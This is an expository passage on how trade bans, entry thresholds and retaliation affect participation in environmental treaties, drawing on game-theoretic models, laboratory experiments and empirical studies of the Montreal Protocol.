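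Barrett and Dannenberg think the Montreal Protocol worked this way, with its trade bans creating a tipping point and its entry rule getting countries past it. They also cite estimates by the economist Ulrich Wagner that early adopters led other countries to join. However, the model fits the protocol only loosely, because its ten countries are identical and only their number matters, while the protocol's entry rule also depended on how much the ratifying countries consumed.

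A country might also ratify to bring the treaty into force and then fail to contribute. McEvoy and colleagues examine this problem by having the parties pay for an inspector who can impose fines. The fee raises the number of parties needed to make a treaty worthwhile. In the game without trade, three parties would each have 4.5 left after paying a fee of 1.5, less than the 5 each could have without a treaty, so they would need a fourth.

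Barrett considers participation a harder problem than compliance. The worst violation a party would want to commit is to behave as it would outside the treaty. If the parties are willing to punish non-parties severely enough to deter countries from staying out, the same punishment will deter that violation, and lighter punishments will deter smaller ones. This assumes that the parties can detect cheating and would treat a cheating party like a non-party.

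### What happens if non-parties retaliate

So far, the non-parties in this model have accepted the tariffs without retaliating. But they would do better to retaliate, since a country facing a tariff gets 0.7 from that partner if it imposes its own tariff and 0.4 if it does not. William Nordhaus's model of a "climate club" assumes that countries agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't believable.

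If non-parties retaliate against the parties but still trade freely among themselves, joining changes a country's payoff by

(b − c)k − (b − c)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β).

The country now gains 0.3 for each party with which it restores free trade, but it loses 0.3 for each non-party with which it starts a tariff war. In the illustration, this is enough to undo the treaty. At full membership each party still gets 29, but a country that leaves gets 29.3, made up of 5 from not contributing, 18 from the others' contributions and 6.3 from trade under mutual tariffs.

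Once one country leaves, leaving becomes more attractive to the rest. One of the nine remaining parties would get 26.7 by staying and 27.6 by leaving too. This gain of 0.9 is larger than the first leaver's 0.3, because the second leaver faces a tariff war with fewer parties and has free trade with the country already outside. The gain grows with each further departure, until no parties are left and every country is back at 14.

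A minimum participation clause can't rescue this treaty. Even with nine other parties, a country prefers to be outside.

The result depends on how damaging a tariff war is. A country that stays out of a full treaty loses (b − c)(N − 1) in trade. In the illustration this is 2.7, less than the 3 it saves by not contributing. If c were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the country would lose 4.5 in trade, more than it saves, and would end up with 27.5. A treaty of all ten would then hold together.

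It would still be harder to reach. With retaliation, the tipping point is

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)].

When c is 0.5, this gives 7.5, so a country wants to join only once at least eight others have. A suitable entry threshold would be nine ratifications, which would let any two countries block the treaty.

The formula also shows that retaliation always puts the tipping point above half of the other countries. If a government thinks each of the others is as likely to join as to stay out, it expects joining to gain it as much free trade with the parties as it loses with the non-parties. It would still have to bear the cost of contributing, so it would expect to lose by joining. Without retaliation, the tipping point in the illustration was 4.2, slightly under half of the nine other countries, and the same government would narrowly have favoured joining.

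In this version of the model, countries face either a prisoners' dilemma, in which trade threats don't help, or a coordination game, depending on its parameters. Chicken and cooperation games can't occur. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested the coordination game in the laboratory, where groups often failed to coordinate if any single player could trigger the link.

### Whether the parties would carry out the threat

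A government that doesn't believe the parties will cut off its trade has no reason to join. In the version without retaliation, the threat was credible because each party gained 0.1 from every tariff it imposed.

The Montreal Protocol's bans differed in that they came to cover both imports and exports, so the parties also gave up trade. Even if a non-party did nothing in response, the payoffs would look more like those of a tariff war, with each side getting c. In the illustration, cutting off one non-party lowers each party's payoff by 0.3. If that country is determined to stay out, the parties get nothing in return and would do better to keep trading with it.

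Leakage can give the parties a reason to go through with the ban. Suppose nine countries have joined and the tenth has not. If trade stays open, leakage to the tenth country cancels half of one country's contribution. Since each contribution is worth 2 to every country, each party loses 1. If the parties ban trade together, each loses only 0.3 instead. They are better off imposing the ban even if it never persuades the tenth country to join.

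The result may change if each party acts separately. A party that stopped only its own ninth of the leakage would gain about 0.11 and lose 0.3, so it would prefer to leave the ban to the others. A treaty that requires every party to ban the trade deals with this second free-rider problem. If leakage is severe, a party could gain overall even from acting separately. For example, if the non-party cancelled two contributions, as in the earlier CFC example, a party that stopped a ninth of this leakage would gain about 0.44, more than the 0.3 it would lose.

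Leakage makes it harder for a small group to cooperate on its own, but Barrett and Dannenberg expect it to make the group more willing to link cooperation to trade. The Montreal Protocol's import ban both limited leakage and put pressure on non-parties to join.

A trade restriction can stop leakage without making a country join, however. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, separates these two purposes. A government that charges its own companies for carbon emissions could also charge importers for the emissions from making their goods, and refund the charge to its exporters. This would stop foreign producers from gaining an advantage, but their countries could still free ride on the government's efforts. To deter free riding, a restriction has to cost a country more than the country saves by staying out.

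A wide trade ban can impose that cost, but it may be less believable than a narrow one. The parties to an ozone treaty have an obvious interest in blocking CFC imports. If they also stopped buying coffee from a non-party, the non-party would lose more, but the parties would prevent no leakage and would have to buy their coffee elsewhere. Barrett warns that the most potent trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

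More detailed models also find that trade threats work only under certain conditions. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (Naghavi, 2010) examines what happens if the World Trade Organization withdraws trade concessions from countries that ignore environmental standards. When the standards are not too strict compared with the damage from pollution, every country complies and keeps free trade. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the environmental damage they suffer. Depending on how unequal the groups are, the threat of an embargo may secure a global agreement, or it may be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the parties would not want to carry out the threat, though payments between countries can sometimes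 make it credible.

A believable threat seems to have worked in a dispute over steel, though under a trade agreement rather than an environmental one. As Barrett recounts, the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. Those rules allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. It chose politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in presidential elections, and planned to start in December 2003, less than a year before the next election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, and the European tariffs never took effect.

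## When do trade threats fail in models and experiments?

In theory, a trade threat and an entry threshold can bring every country into a treaty if governments recognize that joining is in their interest and expect enough others to recognize it too. Economists have used laboratory games to test how often people do both, and have built models that replace the identical countries assumed so far with more realistic ones.

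### Students playing the linked game

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in anonymous groups of five. In each round, every player handed in a red or black card. A red card meant contributing to the public good, though the researchers didn't mention public goods or trade in the instructions.

Contributing had the same costs and benefits as in the earlier illustration (α = 5 and β = 2). In the unlinked game, players kept all their gains from trade whichever card they chose, so a black card always paid 3 tokens more. In the linked game, players with different cards imposed tariffs on each other and gained nothing from that trade. Free trade with a partner was worth 3 tokens in the "high" version of the experiment and 1 token in the "low" version. The linked game therefore had these payoffs:

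| Red cards from the other four players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gains from trade: red | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High gains from trade: black | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low gains from trade: red | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low gains from trade: black | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

In the high version, a red card paid more once three of the other four players had chosen red, while in the low version all four had to choose it.

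Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game. It then voted on which game to play for the next five rounds, and repeated this until it had voted four times. Barrett and Dannenberg compared three voting rules:

- Unilateral: one vote for linking made the whole group play the linked game.
- Multilateral: linking needed three votes in the high version and four in the low version. Players who had voted for it then had to hand in red cards for all five rounds.
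- Majority: linking needed the same number of votes, but nobody had to hand in a red card.

The multilateral rule works like a minimum participation clause. Twenty groups played under each rule in each version. The table shows how many groups linked and how they performed in the last five rounds.

| Rule and gains from trade | Linked after first vote | Linked after last vote | Red cards in linked groups | Tokens per round, linked | Tokens per round, unlinked |
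|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Majority, high | 35% | 85% | 97% | 21.4 | 18.1 |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Majority, low | 25% | 40% | 90% | 13.2 | 10.1 |

Under the unilateral rule, groups usually linked early but often failed to coordinate. In the high version, 19 groups tried linking and 15 of them coordinated well. In the low version, all 20 tried it but fewer than half succeeded, and linked groups never earned significantly more than unlinked ones. Under the multilateral rule, groups were slower to link, but nearly all of those that linked coordinated.

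A failed attempt to link could leave a group worse off than not trying. If one player in the high version hands in a black card, the group's average payoff is 16.2 tokens, less than the 17 it would get in the unlinked game with no contributions. After the first vote in the high version under the unilateral rule, red cards made up 85% of those handed in by linked groups and 37% of those handed in by unlinked groups, yet both earned 18.9 tokens. Groups also rarely recovered. After 15 of the 18 coordination failures under the unilateral rule, the group either failed again or went back to the unlinked game.

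Across linked and unlinked groups, the multilateral rule produced higher earnings than the unilateral rule in the low version. In the high version, earnings did not differ significantly, because the delay in linking offset the better coordination. In both versions, the worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule.

The binding duty seems to have mattered more than the number of votes, since the majority rule did no better overall than the unilateral one. This supports designing treaties so that ratification commits a country to act once the threshold is met, as the Montreal Protocol did.

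Under the multilateral rule, a player could not lose by voting to link, yet many voted against it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that some expected the others to behave the same way in both games. If a player in the high version thinks the other four will choose their cards by tossing a coin, the player expects 21 tokens from a black card in the unlinked game but only 12 from a red card in the linked game. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never played the linked game reported similar expectations of the others in both games, while those who had played it expected the others to behave differently in the two games.

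### Why groups stayed in the prisoners' dilemma

An earlier experiment, reported in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), gave students a more direct choice between a prisoners' dilemma and a game with a tipping point. The students again played in groups of five, this time at the University of Magdeburg. Each group chose a game by simple majority, played it for five rounds and then voted again, for a total of four votes.

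The prisoners' dilemma used the same α and β, so players got 10 each if all contributed and 5 each if nobody did. In the tipping game, a player who didn't contribute got 5 regardless of what the others did. If everyone contributed, each player got 10 in one version, as in the prisoners' dilemma, and 8 in the other.

When players could earn 10 in the tipping game, 11 of the 20 groups chose it at the first vote, and all 20 chose it from the second vote onwards. When they could earn only 8, every group started with the prisoners' dilemma and half never switched. After the last vote in this version, the 11 groups in the prisoners' dilemma contributed 10% of the time and earned 5.5 per round, while the nine groups in the tipping game contributed 94% of the time and earned 7.5.

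Groups that cooperated fairly well in the prisoners' dilemma were less likely to leave it, so their early success probably cost them money. Among players whose groups never left, 82% would have recommended the prisoners' dilemma to new players. In a typical answer, one player wished them "a more cooperative group than the one I had".

The groups that switched may have had more capable members. However, some players voted for the prisoners' dilemma both before and after their group switched to the tipping game, and three-quarters of them earned more after the switch. Barrett and Dannenberg had 20 other groups try both games before voting, with the tipping game paying 8. Fifteen later chose the tipping game at least once. The other five, which had failed to coordinate when they first tried it, never chose it.

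Barrett and Dannenberg compare the Montreal Protocol to the version of the game that could pay 10. The protocol limited CFCs but let industry choose the substitutes, so governments didn't have to accept a less efficient policy to get one they could enforce. Negotiators may be slower to adopt a trade threat when it requires an obvious sacrifice.

Neither experiment can predict how often governments would fail. The students were told not to talk to each other, while diplomats can spend years explaining their intentions, which should help them coordinate. But the students had exact payoff tables and had answered test questions correctly before they began. Governments must estimate the costs and benefits, which differ between countries, and they face pressure from domestic industries. The experiments also guaranteed free trade in the unlinked game. In reality, a failed attempt to link might damage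 trade cooperation that would otherwise have continued. The results are most useful as a warning that people can miss a cooperative outcome even when the rules favour it and they understand the payoffs.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that a "climate club" of countries adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Unlike the EU's carbon border levy, the tariff would not depend on the emissions from making each product. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Nordhaus's simulations produced full, partial or no participation, depending on the carbon price and tariff.

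An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 2 million tonnes for each dollar of carbon price. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive ones cost as much as the carbon price, so the average cost per tonne is half the carbon price. At $25 a tonne, the country cuts 50 million tonnes at a cost of $625 million. At $50 the cost is $2.5 billion, and at $100 it is $10 billion. Each doubling of the price quadruples the cost, because the country cuts twice as many tonnes at twice the average cost.

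Now suppose that each percentage point of the club's tariff costs the country $1 billion. If we leave out the country's own benefit from lower emissions, it would join a club with a $25 carbon price to avoid a 1% tariff, and a club with a $50 price to avoid a 3% tariff. It would join a club with a $100 price only if the tariff were above 10%. A club that raises its carbon price without raising its tariff may therefore lose members.

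Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find which countries would end up in the club. Barrett and Dannenberg object that this hides how difficult it might be to reach that outcome. If countries are in a coordination game, a club could easily fail to form even though the algorithm finds full participation.

Barrett and Dannenberg's model also relies on a promise, but a weaker one than the pledge not to retaliate that Nordhaus assumes. Their promise binds only countries that have chosen to join a treaty, and only after the treaty enters into force.

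Other large simulations disagree about how well trade penalties work. Eichner and Pethig cite one by Kai Lessmann and colleagues (2009), in which import tariffs had significant potential to raise participation and welfare, and one by Claudia Kemfert (2004), in which trade sanctions did not necessarily get outsiders to join.

### Countries that differ

In Eichner and Pethig's model, two groups of five countries produce and burn fossil fuel, trade it for other goods and tax their carbon emissions. Nine countries have joined a treaty, and the tenth must either join or face a complete trade embargo. The threat is credible only if no member would lose by carrying it out.

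If the groups differed only in climate damage, the embargo was either ineffective or counterproductive in the simulations. The counterproductive cases occurred when climate damage was low and the groups were similar. In those cases, the tenth country preferred to join under open trade but preferred to stay out under an embargo.

This happens partly because identical countries have nothing to trade with each other. If the tenth country joins and adopts the same carbon tax as the rest, its trade stops anyway, so an embargo takes away nothing it would have had as a member. In these cases the outsider even does better under the embargo than with open trade, which is possible because carbon taxes and emissions also change when trade stops.

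When members differ in fuel demand, they have something to trade with each other, so cutting off an outsider hurts the outsider more and the members less. The table shows results for a medium cost of extracting fuel, with the first group's fuel-demand parameter fixed at 100 and the second group's varying.

| Second group's fuel demand | Full treaty stable with open trade? | Full treaty stable under an embargo? | Effect of the embargo |
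|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 68 | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |
| 68 to 84 | No | Yes | Effective if members carry it out |
| 84 to 119 | No | No | Ineffective |
| 119 to 148 | No | Yes | Effective if members carry it out |
| 148 to 168 | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |

In both ranges where the embargo would be effective, at least some members would lose by imposing it, so the tenth country could stay out without expecting an embargo. Eichner and Pethig found the same problem at every extraction cost they tried.

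Payments between members could make the threat credible if the members as a whole gained from the embargo, because the winners could then compensate the losers. At the medium extraction cost, this worked in part of the range from 68 to 84, but nowhere between 119 and 148. It never worked at very high or very low extraction costs.

Eichner and Pethig caution that these results come from simulations with particular numbers, because the model was too complex to give general results. The parameters don't describe ten actual countries, so the simulations can show one way an embargo may fail, but not how likely that failure is. The embargo also stops all trade, so it is a harsher and less believable threat than the Montreal Protocol's narrow bans.

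Earlier models also gave mixed results. Eichner and Pethig cite one by Barrett (1999) in which a trade ban was effective but not credible, and another by Martina Lui Chui Ying (2010) in which sanctions could be credible but couldn't bring every country into the agreement.

### Starting with too few members

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, examined what happens when a group of countries uses trade sanctions to grow and outsiders respond with tariffs of their own. If the group was below a certain size, the damage from retaliation dominated and the group fell apart. Sanctions made membership more stable in larger groups, which could then grow.

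The earlier ten-country game shows how tariffs can make a small treaty collapse. Without trade measures, each party to the stable treaty of three gets 15, including its gains from free trade, compared with 14 if there is no treaty. Suppose the three impose tariffs on the other seven, the seven retaliate, and trade between a party and an outsider is then worth 0.5 instead of 1. Each party now gets 6 from the public good, 2 from trade with the other two parties and 3.5 from trade with the seven outsiders. The total of 11.5 is less than the 14 it would get with no treaty. With the same numbers, a treaty of all ten would hold together.

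In a summary of their later article, published in 2021, Hagen and Schneider add that a climate club must be large before it introduces trade sanctions. They consider Europe and the United States indispensable members. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, the disruption to trade can cause substantial welfare losses, so membership alone is a poor measure of success. In *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Hagen and Schneider (2022) argue that trade threats are better at keeping members in a global club than at building one from a small base.

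A treaty can avoid starting too small by delaying its trade measures until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol had an entry threshold that delayed the whole treaty, while the Kigali Amendment set a separate, higher threshold for its trade ban.

### Bargaining over the threshold

In their experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg set the number of votes needed for linking, but treaty negotiators have to agree on a threshold. Hagen and Schneider cite two papers on this subject. Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice (2009) treat the threshold as something countries choose, and Hans-Peter Weikard, Leo Wangler and Andreas Freytag (2015) consider thresholds for countries that differ from one another.

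The ten-country game shows why countries might disagree about the threshold. Without a trade threat, a threshold of ten gives every country 20 from the public good. A threshold of nine gives the nine parties 18 each and the country left out 23, so each country would prefer nine if it could be sure of being the one left out.

A trade threat removes much of this conflict when countries are identical and outsiders don't retaliate. Any threshold from six to ten can then lead to full membership, with 29 for each country. But disagreement returns if one country finds contributing unusually expensive. In the earlier example, nine countries save 3 each by not contributing and the tenth saves 6. The tenth country's payoffs are:

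- 29 if it joins the other nine
- 29.6 if it stays out and the nine go ahead
- 17 if there is no treaty

The tenth country stays out if the threshold is nine. If the threshold is ten, it would block the treaty by refusing and would lose 12, so it should join without any payment.

But the other nine may not be willing to let the treaty fail. They would get 27.1 each by going ahead without the tenth country and only 14 each by giving up. If the tenth country refused to ratify, they would have good reason to lower the threshold to nine, and it might hold out in the hope that they would.

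A threshold of ten also lets the reluctant country ask for more. Its ratification is worth 15 to each of the others if they believe the treaty will fail without it, but only 1.9 if they can go ahead without it. A very large CFC consumer could have used its veto over the Montreal Protocol's entry into force to do the same.

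## Did the trade measures bring countries into the ozone treaty?

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, as the theory of trade threats predicts. But the trade bans began at about the same time as countries gained other reasons to join, including new substitutes for CFCs and money for poorer countries. The dates on which countries joined are therefore not enough to show whether the bans brought them in.

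### The participation record

Twenty-four countries signed the protocol in September 1987, and 46 had signed by the time it took effect. Signing shows support, but a country becomes a party only by ratifying or acceding to the treaty.

| Date | Participation | Incentives to join |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | 24 countries sign | The text includes trade bans and a ten-year delay for developing countries |
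| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect | |
| January 1990 | | The import ban begins |
| June 1990 | | The parties agree to create the Multilateral Fund |
| 1991 | China joins | |
| 1992 | India joins | |
| January 1993 | | The export ban begins |
| Late 1999 | More than 170 countries are parties | |
| 2009 | Every state is a party | |

*The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999) gives the figure for 1999. By that count, at least 120 countries joined without having signed before the treaty took effect. Some of them did not exist in 1987. The Soviet Union became a party in November 1988, and after it broke up, many of the new states joined in their own right. The growth in membership therefore overstates how many governments changed their minds.

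The treaty allows parties to withdraw after four years, but according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), none has ever done so.

Countries had to ratify each amendment separately, so the number of ratifications gives a rough check on how much the trade bans mattered. Duval reports that by November 1999, 136 countries had ratified the London Amendment and 101 the Copenhagen Amendment. The Copenhagen Amendment added limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide, but the bans on trading those chemicals with non-parties had not yet begun. So about a hundred governments accepted new limits without facing an immediate loss of trade in the main chemicals covered, though some may have expected bans to follow. The London Amendment's higher count is hard to interpret because it was two years older and had created the Multilateral Fund.

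### How governments reacted to the bans

The negotiators of the trade rules later disagreed about the purpose of the rules. Some believed the main aim was to bring as many countries as possible into the treaty. Others thought the main aim was to stop CFC producers from moving to non-parties, and that wider participation was a side effect.

Some developing countries noticed the threat. Duval records that Malaysia called the treaty "a trade war by environmental decree", while India and China registered strong reservations. But these objections don't show that the threat made them join. Developing countries also complained that the 1987 text called for financial and technical help without creating any way to deliver it.

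Some non-parties' efforts to avoid the bans are better evidence. The protocol has an Implementation Committee of ten parties that handles compliance problems. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how the committee also examined data from non-parties to decide which of them deserved an exemption from the bans. Governments that sent their data presumably expected the bans to hurt them. However, Colombia, for example, was already meeting the limits and preparing to join, so the bans may have sped up its paperwork without changing its policy.

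Countries that imported CFCs had reason to worry about losing their supply if they stayed out of the treaty, because few companies made the chemicals. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a source that put the number of manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances at only 15, and says the possible loss of trade was a significant incentive to join. The small number of suppliers makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the threat swayed any particular government.

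In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), the economist Ulrich Wagner looked for statistical evidence that countries influenced each other's decisions to join. In his model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Each ratification speeds up others if it makes membership more attractive to the remaining countries, and slows them down if it makes free riding easier.

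Suppose joining costs three countries 2, 4 and 6, and the benefit of membership starts at zero and grows by 1 a year. If the countries ignore each other, they join in years 2, 4 and 6. If each existing party adds 1 to the benefit of joining, they join in years 2, 3 and 4. If each existing party subtracts 0.5, they join in years 2, 4.5 and 7.

Three countries with costs of 2, 3 and 4 would also join in years 2, 3 and 4 if they ignored each other, so the dates alone don't show whether the countries influenced each other. An economist also needs information about each country's costs and benefits, and a model of how governments decide. Wagner used ratification dates and such a model to estimate the direction and strength of the influence.

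Barrett and Dannenberg infer from these estimates that early parties influenced other countries' decisions to join. This fits the theory of a tipping point, but trade isn't the only possible reason for that influence. Each new party also enlarged the market for CFC substitutes and may have made it more embarrassing to stay out. Wagner explored different mechanisms by changing the model and recalculating what would have happened, though the results depend on how well the model describes real governments.

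### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

The trade threat was probably unnecessary for some rich countries. The United States expected benefits far above its costs even if it acted alone, and it accounted for about a third of the world's CFC production and consumption. A few countries in that position could provide much of the participation needed to bring the treaty into force.

*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s fitted a theory of voluntary contributions, in which each country makes the cut that suits it best given what the others do (Nash behaviour). Sandler and Murdoch's related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation. If Murdoch and Sandler are right, the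 treaty's first targets largely reflected what governments were willing to do anyway.

Wagner (2009) later challenged the data, arguing that Murdoch and Sandler's *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* relied largely on imputed emissions, which are estimates used where data are missing. These estimates showed larger cuts than the figures countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme.

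Imputation can also create a relationship that isn't real. Suppose nobody has emissions data for three countries with national incomes of 100, 200 and 300, so an analyst assumes that each emitted 0.1 units per unit of income in the first year and 0.08 in the last. The estimated cuts are then 2, 4 and 6, exactly in proportion to income, whatever the countries actually did. A researcher who later uses these estimates will find that richer countries made bigger cuts, but only because of the analyst's assumption.

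Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their use of World Resources Institute data by arguing that policymakers would have responded to the information available at the time, which was this dataset. That is a fair point about what governments believed, but it is less helpful for measuring how much they cut, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

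Swanson and Mason (2002) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*. They compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperative management with those implied by countries acting separately, and rejected the view that the protocol merely recorded what countries would have done without it.

Such comparisons need a believable estimate of emissions without a treaty, and upcoming negotiations may have distorted the baseline. A country that expects its future limit to be a percentage of its current production has a reason to produce more now. If it makes 110 tonnes instead of 100 in the baseline year, a 50% cut leaves it with 55 tonnes instead of 50. It will also appear to have cut 55 tonnes, although it made 10 of them only because of the negotiations. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund found evidence of this behaviour in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons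 in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2003), using a model with two players, the United States and the rest of the world. The net effect was higher world CFC production.

We can learn little from this debate about the countries that most needed persuading. The cuts that Murdoch and Sandler studied mostly happened before the import ban began in 1990, when the treaty had few members outside the industrialized world. A rich country's willingness to cut its emissions in 1988 doesn't explain why a developing country with growing demand for refrigerators joined several years later.

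### Cheaper and better substitutes

A country has less reason to stay out of a treaty on CFCs if it can easily replace them. People still disagree about whether the treaty led to the development of substitutes or was made possible by them. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued that the agreement set off a vast research effort. Others claim that substitutes were already available, or that industry supported limits because it had made a technical breakthrough. Either way, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

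Who owned the substitutes mattered as well as their price. According to the Stimson Center, India feared becoming dependent on technology from developed countries, and those countries worried about protecting their companies' intellectual property. The London Amendment committed the parties to transfer the best available substitutes quickly. A country that joined could therefore expect easier access to the new chemicals, and it would avoid the trade measures that made the old ones harder for non-parties to buy and sell.

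Cheaper substitutes and a trade ban can both be necessary for a country to join, in which case it is pointless to divide the credit between them. Suppose replacing CFCs costs a country 10 in 1989 but only 2 in 1993, and losing trade with the parties would cost it 3 in either year. If we ignore its own benefit from protecting the ozone layer, the country stays out in 1989 and joins in 1993. Without the ban, it would still have stayed out in 1993 to save the 2, so its decision to join depended on both the ban and the cheaper substitutes.

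### More time and money for developing countries

The ten-year delay applied to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the original controlled substances per person when the treaty took effect. During the delay, they could increase their consumption as long as it stayed under 0.3 kg per person. A country of 100 million people that used 5,000 tonnes could therefore expand to nearly 30,000 tonnes. After the delay, Duval explains, the country's limits would be based on 0.3 kg per person or its average consumption in 1995–1997, whichever was lower.

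This made joining easy at first, because a developing country could keep trading with the parties and put off its own cuts for a decade. But it might reconsider its membership once the cuts came due, and *Who will win the ozone game* identifies the grace period as a cause of instability. The same game-theoretic analysis suggests that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over payments and failed to use it. Rich countries needed their participation, because growing use of CFCs in populous countries could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere.

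The parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a manufacturer was going to spend $3 million on a new refrigerator line, and a CFC-free line would cost $5 million, the incremental cost would be $2 million. Developed countries contribute according to the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own costs, and the money is supposed to come on top of their other aid.

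Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's Executive Committee. According to the Stimson Center, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients alone can control the money. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects.

The Fund began with $240 million, according to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996). Duval gives its budget as $500 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999. By November 2023, contributions totaled $5 billion, with nearly $1 billion more budgeted for 2024–2026.

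Donors did not always pay on time. Of the $393 million they had pledged for 1991–1994, the Fund had received $216 million by October 1994 and had paid out $25 million. Duval reports that India then threatened to leave the protocol unless developed countries honoured their commitments. Both trade bans were in force by then, so India would have faced them if it had left. Its government either thought it could bear the loss of trade or was bluffing. India stayed, and donors eventually paid about 88% of their contributions for 1991–1995.

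In 1996, China's government also warned that it couldn't meet its commitments without more funding and technology, and estimated that removing CFCs from refrigerator production would cost $260 million. At the same time, state planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. These statements suggest that the Fund mattered a great deal, but both governments were bargaining for more money, so they had reason to exaggerate.

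The Fund also had the free-rider problem among donors that Barrett describes. Duval argues that failing to contribute would breach the London Amendment, but the United States maintained that contributions were not a legal obligation.

### Telling the trade bans and the Fund apart

These explanations are hard to separate in China's case. The import ban began in January 1990, the parties agreed to create the Fund that June, and China joined in 1991. Its government could have been responding to the ban, the Fund, or the expectation that most other countries would join. India joined in 1992 in much the same circumstances.

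Researchers also have no obvious comparison group. The import ban applied to all non-parties from the same date, so no similar countries outside the treaty escaped it. Comparing countries that traded heavily in CFCs with those that traded little would be more informative. If the bans drove participation, the heavy traders should have joined sooner. But heavy traders may have been richer or better informed, which would give them other reasons to join early.

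Another possible test is to compare similar developing countries just below and just above the limit of 0.3 kg per person, since only those below it could get extra time and money. If both groups joined equally quickly, the aid was probably not decisive for countries like them. But there may have been too few countries near the limit for a reliable comparison, and the result might not apply to China or India, which were far from it.

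*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) reports a shortage of studies of the protocol that use modern statistical methods to separate causes. The paper examines trade agreements between smaller groups of countries. These agreements took effect at different times, and only some mentioned ozone.

### Ozone clauses in regional trade agreements

Lundberg and colleagues found 44 regional trade agreements that required their members to control ozone-depleting substances, comply with the Montreal Protocol, or both. The earliest were the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, both of which took effect in 1994. In 36 of the agreements, the clauses were legally binding and members could enforce them through the agreement's dispute procedure. A country that broke such a clause could therefore face tariffs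 on a much wider range of goods than the protocol's own trade bans covered.

Countries in trade agreements with ozone clauses ratified the protocol's amendments faster. Trade agreements without these clauses also made ratification more likely in any given year. Lundberg and colleagues think countries may have hurried to ratify to protect their gains from trade. This is some of the most direct statistical evidence that trade can affect ratification, but it concerns amendments, mostly ratified by countries already in the protocol. Governments that sign many trade agreements may also simply be quicker to ratify treaties.

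The study also found that after countries signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, their consumption of several groups of ozone-depleting substances rose relative to their limits under the protocol. Most remained in compliance because they had been well below those limits. For example, a country with a limit of 100 tonnes might go from using 60 to using 75. Ozone clauses offset or reversed this increase for many substances.

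Clauses that members could enforce through the agreement's dispute procedure did not work noticeably better than clauses they couldn't, although one would expect a difference if the effect came mainly from fear of tariffs. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that a link to the binding Montreal Protocol may have been enough. The clauses may also have drawn officials' attention to the protocol or given domestic supporters an argument, neither of which requires a believable threat.

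Some of the progress on ozone harmed the climate. As limits on HCFCs tightened, countries used more HFCs, which the protocol did not yet control. Trade agreements strengthened this shift, and the ozone clauses did nothing noticeable to prevent it.

### When the rule-breaker is already a party

The bans on trade with non-parties don't apply to a party that fails to make its cuts. Instead, the other parties can offer it assistance, issue a formal caution, or suspend its rights under the treaty, including rights concerning trade.

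Russia tested this in the mid-1990s. It had ratified the London Amendment in the weeks around the Soviet Union's collapse, and later adjustments brought the deadline for ending production and consumption of several substances forward to January 1996. In May 1995, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine also warned that they would have trouble complying.

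The other parties couldn't easily isolate Russia. Werksman cites an expert assessment that Russia accounted for more than 60% of the controlled substances consumed in its region and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries with formerly planned economies. Cutting off all its exports would have hurt those countries too. Russia also continued to support the treaty's aims, and said it was unable to comply rather than unwilling.

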